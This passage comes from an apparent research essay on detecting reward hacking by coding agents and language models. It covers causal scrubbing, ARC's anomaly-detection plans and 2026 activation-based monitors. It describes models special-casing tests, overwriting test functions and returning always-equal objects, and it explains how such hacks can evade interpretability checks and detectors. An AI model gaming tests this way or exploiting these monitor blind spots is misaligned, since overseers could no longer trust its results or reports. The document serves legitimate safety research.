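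We can use the model's mistakes for a rough trial of the per-input test, although mistakes, unlike hacks, lose reward. They are about as rare here as hacks are in the coding example, and the explanation of normal behavior leaves most of them out. In this trial, the analyst would flag every prompt on which the circuit and the model disagree. They would disagree on about 193 of the 225 mistakes. If the circuit matched 99.5% of the correct answers, as it did in the main experiment, they would also disagree on about 129 of those. The analyst would therefore flag about 320 of the 26,000 prompts, and about 60% of those would be real mistakes. That is a useful signal, given that nobody was looking for mistakes when they found the circuit.

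The results also suggest that a hypothesis about normal behavior is unlikely to explain a different behavior by accident. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 answered wrongly on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced only 54% of the wrong answers, compared with 80% of the correct ones. In a separate test on the name task, giving mistakes half the total weight in the search raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

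Part of the difference arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and any small disturbance can then change the result. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close calls. For a Llama model on hard science questions, one circuit matched 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of mistakes, and only 46.7% of the close correct answers. On the name task, the difference between mistakes and correct answers remained after this adjustment. For the coding agent, the test will therefore tend to flag honest solutions that the agent only just managed to find, so the trusted set should include plenty of these narrow successes.

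### Extreme scores and changes of wording

Some large failures on single inputs are artifacts of how researchers calculate the score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies a common score that divides the circuit's response to a change in the input by the full model's response, so a perfect circuit scores 1. If the model's response is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.75, the score is 0.94. If the model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, the score is 6, which looks far worse, although the circuit is off by 0.05 in both cases. The paper concludes that most of the extreme variation between inputs is harmless.

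An analyst can avoid this problem by subtracting instead of dividing, as in the per-input gap. The criticism also doesn't explain the name circuit's failures, because KL divergence involves no such ratio and the circuit gave wrong answers.

Another result from Wu and colleagues is more troubling for the test. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts about matching verbs to subjects, written in several sentence patterns, and found the most important connections for each prompt separately. The resulting circuits fell into two groups, with many shared connections within each group and almost none between them. The model apparently uses different routes for the same grammatical task depending on the wording. The researchers doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every wording, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

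If coding agents work similarly, an honest fix to an oddly worded bug report could use a route that no trusted task used, and the test would flag it. But overlap between two circuits is only indirect evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that overlap can be a poor guide to whether a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. The analyst should scrub the agent on reworded versions of trusted tasks and measure the gaps directly.

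### False alarms on new solutions

ARC recognized the problem of honest novelty from the start. In the diamond example, suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, so it normally appears safe because nobody disturbed it. If a thief later arrives and the AI stops the theft with a clever defense, the diamond appears safe for a new reason. Anomaly detection might flag this defense as just as suspicious as tampering with the cameras.

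Filan pressed Xu on this point with several examples, including a diamond that the AI can protect only by beating the devil at chess. Xu agreed that this would probably count as a different mechanism, and proposed checking only part of the causal chain. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, that it is there, but it may be there for any reason. For the coding agent, the tests should pass because the program works, regardless of how the agent came to write it.

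To separate the two parts, ARC suggested using more than one sensor. Suppose a camera and a weight sensor each report a diamond half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both sensors would report it a quarter of the time. Instead, both report it half the time, because the real diamond causes both readings. This is still true when a new defense protects the diamond. Tampering has to fool each sensor separately, so the usual explanation for their agreement no longer applies. ARC set this proposal aside until it had a clearer definition of an explanation.

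A researcher who left ARC in early 2025 was much more pessimistic. In their example, a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to see how any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defense but exclude tampering with the cameras. Colleagues at ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur but expected them only in outlandish situations. The former researcher thought that a thief with an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one. Neither side had a working algorithm that could settle the disagreement.

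In the coding example, the disagreement is about the 5%. If unusual honest solutions make up 0.1% of the honest successes, the test flags about 8 of them along with the 100 hacks, so about 93% of the flags are hacks. If they make up 20%, the test flags 1,580 of them, and only about 6% of the flags are hacks. The share of unusual solutions will probably be larger for more capable agents, since people use them partly to find solutions that nobody has thought of.

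### Which facts need no explanation

The former ARC researcher's other main objection was that they saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation can accept as given. It has to accept some. When a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", there is nothing further to find inside the model, because it learned from its training text that the two words go together. But if an explanation can accept any fact, it can also accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to", and then it would miss the case in which the model behaves well only because it is being observed.

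The same problem arises with the coding agent. An analyst might reasonably accept without explanation that the agent knows Python syntax, but also accepting that "the agent's code passes the tests" would assume what the analysis needed to explain.

The researcher also thought ARC could not simply try to explain everything, because the search for explanations has a limited budget. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the mechanism that matters for safety.

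Christiano answered in 2026, after returning to ARC, that the group no longer wants to treat any fact about a pure computation as a given. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess program's own operations how much losing a queen reduces its chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world, such as which words people tend to write together, have to come from data. Christiano prefers the simplest such facts that suffice. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would not use it as a starting point.

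*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, gives a reason for treating facts about the model differently from facts about the outside world. Training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to make the model look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them. Nothing has optimized the outside world this way, so researchers can safely learn about it from samples.

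To avoid the budget problem, ARC now separates the explanation from the estimator that uses it. The explanation, π, would record the structure that the model learned in training, and might be about as large as the model. Researchers would use the estimator with π to answer questions about the model's behavior, and could increase its computing budget, m. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that a model's behavior contains an enormous amount of detail with no structure behind it. π would leave out this detail, but the estimator would capture more of it as m grows.

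The unexplained part of a circuit analysis currently mixes learned mechanisms that the analyst missed with accidental detail that has no further explanation. If ARC's method worked, it would put every learned mechanism into π, including the one for special-casing, and leave only the accidental detail to the estimator. The former researcher's objection would then apply only to facts about the world, where it is less serious but still unresolved. The objection still holds for circuit analysis today, because analysts have to judge for themselves which unexplained parts matter.

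### ARC's current plan

*Returning to ARC* describes a plan to find explanations for a model's behavior in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train it against those predictions. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives a less than even chance. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks a failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it studies.

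This plan no longer centers on comparing a success with its usual explanation. The ARC researcher's overview lists this method, mechanistic anomaly detection, as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner". If it worked, it would cure reward hacking, but nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. Practical versions exist, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found none that worked across all the models and tasks tested.

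ARC's estimator could still provide a warning on individual inputs in another way. In a discussion below the post, a reader asked how the method would reveal that a chess program had stopped trying to win. Christiano replied that the estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall, because the explanation would include whatever mechanism made the program play badly, but that the method would never output "the model is not trying". Researchers could similarly use the estimator to estimate the probability that an investigation of the model's current actions would find something badly wrong. This estimate should rise sharply when the model starts to misbehave.

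For the coding agent, the question might be how likely a careful reviewer is to reject the fix. An honest solution would not raise that estimate just by being unusual, which would remove the main source of false alarms in the per-input test. But the estimate could stay low for a hack that no reviewer would recognize. Christiano acknowledges this limit and in that case would return to the original problem of defining success by its causes.

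## When a reward hack leaves no visible gap

The per-input test can miss a hack that any reviewer would recognize. The test works only when scrubbing lowers the reward clearly more on a hacked run than on trusted runs. Whether it does depends on the hypothesis, the trusted tasks and the size of the hack.

### Gains that hide losses

Scrubbing usually makes a model perform worse, but it can improve performance on some inputs. If the analyst looks only at the average, the improvements can cancel out the declines, and a false hypothesis can get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates this with small hand-built computational graphs whose correct explanation the researchers knew in advance. The method did well in a first check, where a graph added four digits in a fixed order and the researchers tested each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. The correct hypothesis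 had a loss of 0, and the loss grew as hypotheses got more of the additions wrong.

Their simplest counterexample uses two-bit inputs. The correct answer is the XOR of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The graph is a bad solution that returns only the first bit, while the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing can therefore replace an input with any other that has the same second bit, which makes the graph's answer equally likely to be 0 or 1.

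| Input | Correct answer | Graph's answer | Original error | Average scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing leaves the average error at 0.5, so the hypothesis looks perfect. But shuffled labels also give 0.5, which means the formula for loss recovered would divide zero by zero. The researchers therefore added an example in which the graph does better than chance.

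In that example, the input is a list of digits followed by a last number that is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the total. The graph adds everything up and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which cancels the mistaken 2 and makes the error 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so this false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

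Gains can also be much larger than losses. The appendix from Redwood Research describes a game in which a model sees a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Half the rounds are EASY and half are HARD, with these rewards:

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

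The model's best strategy is to guess in EASY rounds, for an average reward of 0.5, and to answer "I don't know" in HARD rounds. Its overall average is 0.25. Under a false hypothesis, the model guesses in EASY rounds but gives the *correct* answer in HARD ones. For a HARD round whose correct answer is 1, scrubbing can then use any other HARD round with the answer 1, or any EASY round in which the model guesses 1. The two kinds of replacement are equally common. The HARD replacement produces "I don't know", which earns 0, and the EASY one produces a guess of 1, which is correct and earns 10.

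The average reward in HARD rounds therefore rises from 0 to 5. In EASY rounds, half the guesses become "I don't know", so the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model earns 2.625, more than ten times what the real model earns, because the hypothesis uses the correct answers to choose the replacements.

The coding agent fails 2,000 of its 10,000 tasks, so scrubbing could raise its reward on many of them. If scrubbing breaks all 100 hacks but happens to turn 100 of those failures into passes, the scrubbed agent still passes 8,000 tasks and the reward recovered is 100%. *Practical Pitfalls* warns that such cancellation is more likely when a model does badly at its task.

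Looking at each input separately, as the per-input test does, makes the gaps visible. Scrubbing raises the error by 1 on lists that end in −1 and lowers it by 1 on lists that end in 1, and each of the 100 hacked tasks has a gap of 1.

Gains and losses can still cancel within a single run. Suppose the special-casing mechanism also suppresses the agent's attempts at a real fix. Scrubbing removes both the hack and the suppression, so the agent fixes the bug and the reward is 1 with or without scrubbing. Redwood Research describes a related problem with circuits that restrain a useful rule of thumb. If the hypothesis leaves those circuits out, the rule performs better than it does in the real model, and this gain can hide the loss of something else.

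Comparing outputs as well as rewards would catch this case, because the scrubbed agent writes different code. A reader of Redwood's appendix gave the example of a network that has learned sin(x). If an analyst tests it on data where the right answer is always 0, sin(x) and cos(x) have the same average squared error. A hypothesis under which scrubbing turned sin(x) into cos(x) would therefore get a perfect score, even though the two functions give different outputs.

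But outputs also differ for harmless reasons, such as the names an agent gives its variables. Redwood preferred to compare average losses because it didn't want to require an explanation for every bit of noise in a model. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of data could be decisive on another. For reward hacking, the commenter's argument seems better, since a mechanism that has no net effect on current tasks may cause cheating on later ones.

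Matching outputs still don't prove that an explanation is complete. A reply in the appendix's comments gives the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis that includes only the first term reproduces the output exactly but misses the two terms that cancel. The coding agent might have one component that favors special-casing and another that suppresses it. As long as they balance, a hypothesis can omit both without leaving a gap. If the suppressing component fails on a new task, scrubbing with trusted activations restores the balance and a gap appears, but only after the agent has cheated.

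### Features that coincide

Causal scrubbing depends only on which inputs a hypothesis treats as equivalent. If two features agree on every input in the dataset, hypotheses based on either one permit the same swaps and get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method therefore can't distinguish a detector of one feature from a detector of the other.

In a well-reviewed trusted set, "the tests would pass" and "the bug is fixed" coincide because both are false until the agent makes its fix and true afterwards. Suppose one component tracks whether the tests would pass, and the agent submits its work when this component is active, but the analyst has labeled it "the bug is fixed". On a new task, the agent special-cases the tests, the component becomes active, and the agent submits. The analyst sees only the test results, so they assume the bug is fixed and take the replacement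 activation from trusted runs after the fix. The component is active in those runs too, so the swap changes nothing.

The test might still detect the part of the network that wrote the fake solution, but the agent may have no separate part for that. It could use a single general mechanism, both when it cheats and when it solves the task properly, that finds the easiest code to pass the task's tests. On the trusted tasks that code is a real fix, and on a few others it is an `if` statement with the expected answers.

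To separate the two features, the analyst needs inputs on which they differ, such as a test file with a wrong expected date, so that a correct fix fails, or one that checks so little that a broken program passes. On these inputs the two labels permit different swaps, and the swaps permitted by the wrong label should produce gaps. Someone has to know the correct behavior for each task. The tasks also have to look ordinary, since some models appear to cheat less when a task looks like an evaluation.

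There may be no known way to find such inputs. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a mathematical example, the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, we pick a random smaller number *a*, raise it to the power *n* and divide by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but rare exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

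Someone who knew only this test might conclude that numbers pass because they are prime, and the first hundred numbers that always pass are all prime. But if they then searched for a passing number with a property that is rare among primes, they could easily find a Carmichael number, which is not prime. Reinforcement learning can create the same situation on tasks with no easy honest solution, because most of the ways to pass may be hacks.

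The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by looking for numbers below *n*, other than 1 and *n* − 1, whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, there are none. For example, 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Fermat test doesn't lead obviously to this improvement, and mathematicians didn't have it until the 1970s. Similarly, an analyst whose explanation fits both honest fixes and hacks could have no obvious way to find a better one that distinguishes them.

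ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. Even so, the post gives only about a 20% chance that different mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering. ARC's more recent overview raises a harder case, in which someone scrambles a network's weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing, in any reasonable time, beyond what the program does. An analyst who had only the finished, scrambled network would have no hope of working out its mechanism. ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms.

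A more practical fallback is to make tampering harder than the task. Developers can keep the tests out of the agent's reach and add hidden ones it never sees. ARC considers these defenses plausible but uncomfortable, because safety would depend on developers staying ahead of a system that would exploit any weakness they left.

### Hacks inside the trusted set

If training rewarded special-casing from the start, some of the successes in the trusted set are probably hacks. Suppose that 40% of them come from an honest method A, 30% from an honest method B and 30% from hacking. Under ARC's rule, the verdict on each kind of pass depends on ε, the largest share of the trusted passes that the analyst allows for bad reasons:

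| ε | Method A | Method B | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | normal | normal | normal |
| 30% to just under 40% | normal | suspect | suspect |
| 40% or more | suspect | suspect | suspect |

The hack and method B each account for 30% of the passes, so any ε large enough to exclude the hack also excludes method B. With ε at 30%, the analyst would flag three-sevenths of all honest successes. The rule can't separate honest work from cheating here because it uses only how common each reason is.

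Causal scrubbing has the same problem. A hypothesis that covers only methods A and B recovers about 70% of the reward on the trusted set. That looks like a poor explanation, so the analyst adds components until the score rises. A more thorough analyst includes more of the hack in the normal explanation. The improved hypothesis then explains the hacks too, and new hacks no longer produce a gap.

Even imperfect cleaning of the trusted set helps a great deal. If reviewers remove 95% of the hacks, the remaining successes are about 56% method A, 42% method B and 2% hacking. An ε of 3% then excludes the hacks and keeps both honest methods. The analyst would still lose any honest method rarer than 3%, but that is a much smaller problem than losing method B.

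Reviewers miss the hacks that are hardest to recognize, so the analyst should not rely on reading code alone. Running each solution against tests that the agent never saw would expose most special-casing. The analyst could also build the trusted set from tasks where the agent had no access to the tests. But those tasks differ from the agent's usual work, so honest runs in which it reads the test file might look abnormal.

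Removing every actual hack from the training set may not be enough either. ARC points out that a model can have some probability of tampering even on a training set with no examples of it, so the best explanation of the model's behavior there would include tampering. The coding agent might have had a 2% chance of special-casing a task it then solved honestly. A hypothesis that accounts for the agent's probabilities, not just its actions, would have to describe that tendency.

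### Small hacks on every input

The hacks discussed so far have been rare and large, but many real ones are small and affect almost every input. Their usual cause is a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score another model's answers. Human raters often find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model therefore learns to favor long answers, and the model in training learns to write them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

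The same pattern appears when a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, replaces the reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that reward including something, but length had essentially no relationship with the criteria that reward leaving something out. Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong. The study reports correlations and doesn't establish that length caused the higher scores.

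Suppose that padding an answer raises its chance of passing by 0.01 on every input. If scrubbing removes this advantage, the mean gap is 0.01, exactly as it was for the coding agent that cheated on 1% of its tasks. But no single input now has a gap near 1. If scrubbed runs pass about 90% of the time and the analyst scrubs each input 20 times, the random error in the measured pass rate is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.07

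The effect on each input is about a seventh of the noise. To reduce the noise to a third of the effect, the analyst would need about 8,100 scrubbed runs per input.

Averaging over inputs solves the noise problem. With 10,000 inputs and 20 runs each, the random error in the mean is less than 0.001, so a mean gap of 0.01 is easily detectable. But it could easily be dismissed as normal, because every circuit hypothesis leaves a gap at least that large. Comparing with the trusted set doesn't help, because the padding increased the reward there too, so its effect is already part of the normal range.

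The best remedy is to test the suspected feature while holding everything else fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the effect of length this way in five reward models, using grade-school math problems. Each problem had a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model that scores only correctness should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

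None of the five did. An older model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths but usually preferred the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models were biased against long answers. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length, and the models now penalized length so much that a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. An analyst who looked only for a reward for padding would have missed this penalty.

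Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias by editing the reward model's activations. They averaged its activations on wordy answers, subtracted the average for short ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from each activation h:

h_edited = h − (p · h) p

The difference between long and short answers shrank without any loss of accuracy on the short ones. Similar edits worked for biases involving an answer's position and expressions of doubt. Before the edit, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The method did not work well for flattery or for a preference for particular models' writing styles, neither of which seems to lie along a single direction.

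An analyst could adapt this to circuit analysis by swapping only the wordiness component between answers and measuring the average change in reward. That would show how much of the 0.01 comes from length. But the analyst would have to suspect length first, which the per-input test would not require.

Removing a known bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. More generally, training a model against a detector can push the mechanism into whatever the detector does not measure.

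Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The evaluator has to examine what the newly trained model writes and track several features at once. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with this evidence. By the same reasoning, an analyst who retrains the coding agent needs to scrub fresh runs, because small gaps on the old runs are weak evidence of how the new agent earns its reward.

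### Hypotheses that fit both routes

Each box in an interpretation graph describes only what a part of the network computes, and scrubbing doesn't test how that part computes it. If one box stands for "sorts the list", the score is the same whichever sorting algorithm the network uses. In *Practical Pitfalls*, a graph computed the answer to a yes-or-no question about two numbers, and a hypothesis that described a different calculation that gives the same answers had a loss of 0.

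Two methods that agree on every input in the dataset may disagree elsewhere. *Practical Pitfalls* concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". For the coding agent, a box labeled "writes code that passes the tests" covers both the real fix and the special case, so a hacked run shows no gap.

The analyst can split the box into smaller steps, such as finding the faulty line, working out the correct behavior and writing the change. If the agent copies its answers from the test file, it doesn't need to work out the correct behavior, and its special-casing depends on information that the hypothesis leaves out, so scrubbing would destroy the hack.

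More detail does not guarantee a unique explanation, though. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own, and an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

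When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to learn a huge number of tasks. The researchers also tested the circuits in a fairly easy way, by deleting the rest of the network and checking the answers. Causal scrubbing would probably reject some of these circuits.

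Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that explanations which fit the same data equally well can disagree without limit on new inputs. They recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives. The simplest is a network with random weights, but they consider it a very low bar. For the coding agent, the useful comparison is between "the agent works out the correct behavior" and "the agent copies the expected answers". If both explanations fit the available tasks equally well, the analyst needs tasks on which their predictions differ.

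### Testing a hypothesis with a critic

Finding the alternatives is hard, and an analyst who likes a hypothesis may not search thoroughly. Redwood Research proposed giving the job to an adversary, and credits much of the idea to ARC. After the analyst offers a hypothesis, the adversary adds details to it and checks whether the score changes. A large change means the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

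Redwood calls the combination of the analyst's hypothesis and the critic's addition a join, which permits a swap only if both of them permit it. In the guessing game, the critic could add that the model's output depends on the mode. Scrubbing can then no longer replace a HARD round with an EASY one, so the model goes back to answering "I don't know" in HARD rounds. The average reward drops from 2.625 to the true value of 0.25, which shows that the analyst's hypothesis is false.

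The critic has to choose carefully which detail to add. In the XOR example, adding "the first bit always matters" stops all the swaps and leaves the average error at 0.5. Adding "the first bit matters when the second is 0" instead restores the graph's correct answers on 00 and 10, while its answers on the other inputs remain random. The average error falls to 0.25, which shows that something is wrong.

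In the coding example where 100 accidental gains hid 100 lost hacks, the critic could protect whatever the agent was doing on the tasks it failed. The gains would then disappear, and the reward recovered would fall from 100% to 98.75%.

No join can expose the false hypothesis about the list of digits. The error is always 2, plus the new last number, minus the old one. If scrubbing draws replacements evenly from any group of equivalent inputs, the new and old numbers have the same average, so the mean error stays at 2. A discussion below *Practical Pitfalls* suggests a harsher test that always uses the single worst swap the hypothesis allows. If 1 always replaces the last number, the error is 2 on half the lists and 4 on the other half, so the mean rises to 3. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is, and a nearly correct hypothesis could look as bad as a useless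 one.

Redwood never finished the scheme. The analyst and the critic may divide the same network in incompatible ways, and nobody knows how to combine their hypotheses when that happens. For example, the analyst might group the coding agent's components by the step they perform, while the critic groups them by the kind of information they carry. ARC had worked on essentially this problem without solving it. Redwood also suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. If so, even a finished scheme would offer less certainty than a program that checks mathematical proofs.

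Vague hypotheses are another difficulty, because a critic can only take swaps away, and a hypothesis that puts the whole agent in one box has none to remove. The scheme therefore needs some way to reward specific hypotheses. Redwood had only a rough idea for this, which was to limit how much of the input's variation a hypothesis may preserve.

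## What tests on reward-hacking models show

Most of the hacks discussed so far were invented examples, but researchers have also trained models that hack and built detectors to catch them. Most of these detectors are classifiers trained to distinguish a model's activations on hacks from its activations on honest work. The per-input test needs no examples of hacks, so these experiments don't evaluate it directly, but they do provide evidence about where the signs of hacking appear.

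If a classifier can detect a hack from an autoencoder's features alone, the hack isn't hidden entirely in the error term. When a classifier reads the whole activation, its signal could come from either the features or the error term. Neither result applies to hacks the classifier missed, and any that the people labeling the examples also missed are counted as honest runs.

Most of the studies report an AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

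### Detectors that read features

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor on autoencoder features. For each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, they fine-tuned a clean version on ordinary instructions and a fully hacking version on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is graded. They also fine-tuned four mixed versions of each model on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

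The monitor uses autoencoders trained on the last four layers and a linear classifier trained to tell the clean version's features from the hacking version's. It averages the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers and flags an answer if the average exceeds 0.5. The monitor was not trained on the mixed versions.

GPT-4o labeled which answers were hacks. The researchers scored the monitor against these labels using F1, which is high only if the monitor catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. On the mixed versions, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning in Llama but rose toward the end in Qwen, so a monitor that checked only one stage could miss hacks in one of the models.

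The features therefore carry information about this kind of hacking. However, the classifier was trained to identify which version of the model produced an activation, not which answers were hacks. The two versions were fine-tuned on different datasets, so the classifier may partly be detecting traces of that data. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it learned more than this. Wilhelm and colleagues did not compare the features with the error term, so their results don't show whether the features contain most of the signal.

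In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also used features, but not those of the hacking model. They collected answers from a language model before and after it was trained on human preferences. They then trained a separate network to pick out the later version's answer from a set that also contained four answers from the earlier version. The network's score for an answer serves as an estimate of what the preference training rewarded.

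The score is a weighted sum of the values in the network's last hidden layer, h. With an autoencoder on that layer, and leaving out a constant, it splits into two parts:

score = w · Sae(h) + w · SaeError(h)

The second part is the reward that the features don't explain. Beigi and colleagues added a penalty on this part to the autoencoder's training, so that the autoencoder would favor features that affect the score. Ordinary autoencoder training penalizes errors of the same size equally, even though some affect reward far more than others.

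The researchers then used known hacks to find features that added unusually large amounts to the score. They found 22 such features for a bias toward long answers, including eight for verbose elaboration and six for restating the same point. Using the total contribution of such features, they detected three kinds of hacking with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward model's score and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules suited to each kind of hack. When they retrained the language model with a penalty on the suspicious features, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests, compared with 23.4% before.

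This is good evidence that the features matter to the estimated reward. But the separate network saw only the language model's answers, so its features describe what the rewarded answers have in common. Applied to the coding agent, the method might find a feature for hard-coded answers without showing what made the agent write them. The method also requires about 100 to 500 labeled hacks, so someone must already know about the hack.

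### Detectors that read whole activations

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied reward hacks that arose during reinforcement learning. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, the ability to rewrite the function that tested their code, but never prompted them to use it. Both models learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass.

To look for an internal sign of this, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to coding. The sentences in each pair were as similar as possible, except that only one involved an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in activations across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which correctly sorted all 20 remaining pairs. It separated hacks from other attempts at the coding tasks with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity,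 formality and code style.

Researchers could therefore detect the hack along a direction that can be found without any examples of it. This counts against the idea that reward hacking must look unfamiliar inside a model. But these hacks were blatant, and a model that has just rewritten a test function may represent that fact regardless of what caused the rewrite. The direction could therefore reflect the hack without causing it.

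In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, before it had learned to hack. They had another language model write solutions to coding problems. Some solutions used an exploit, some considered an exploit but rejected it, and some never considered one. They fed these texts to GPT-OSS-20B, which at that stage hardly ever hacked these tasks, and recorded its activations. They then trained a small network to compress the activations up to each point in a text into a short list of numbers, and used the first number as a hacking score.

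They applied the monitor unchanged to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. One of its tricks was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passes every comparison with an expected answer. On single tokens, the monitor had an AUC of 0.995 and outperformed simpler classifiers trained on the same data. Among 553 responses, it flagged every one that contained a hack, plus 14 that were officially labeled as hack-free. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit. One of them included a plan to return an always-equal object but ran out of space before any code.

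Ustaomeroglu and Qu also shifted the model's activations in the direction that lowered the score. Hacking fell from 37.5% of responses to none, and the model kept all of its honest passing answers, although more responses ended without an answer. This is stronger evidence than detection alone because it shows that changing the activations the monitor reads changes whether the model hacks.

Neither result shows how much of the signal an autoencoder would capture. For a linear detector such as Wu and Tang's, this would be easy to check, because its score splits exactly:

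w · x = w · Sae(x) + w · SaeError(x)

Suppose a detector scores hacks 4 points higher than honest runs on average, with 3.2 points coming from the features and 0.8 from the error. Most of the detectable difference is then in the explained part. If instead 0.8 points came from the features and 3.2 from the error, a monitor that used only the features could miss many hacks that the full detector catches. In either case, the analyst would still have to alter each part to learn whether the model uses it.

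### Detectors that need no internals

A hack that is visible in the activations is often also visible in the code. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared activations and code as evidence of hacking in 173,561 programming runs by Qwen3-8B. The agent could edit the tests in some tasks but only read them in others. The prompts permitted shortcuts, because in one check without such prompts, only 0.9% of runs contained shortcuts. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the runs, and the researchers compared hacks only with other attempts at the same problem.

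| Evidence | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations while writing the code | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

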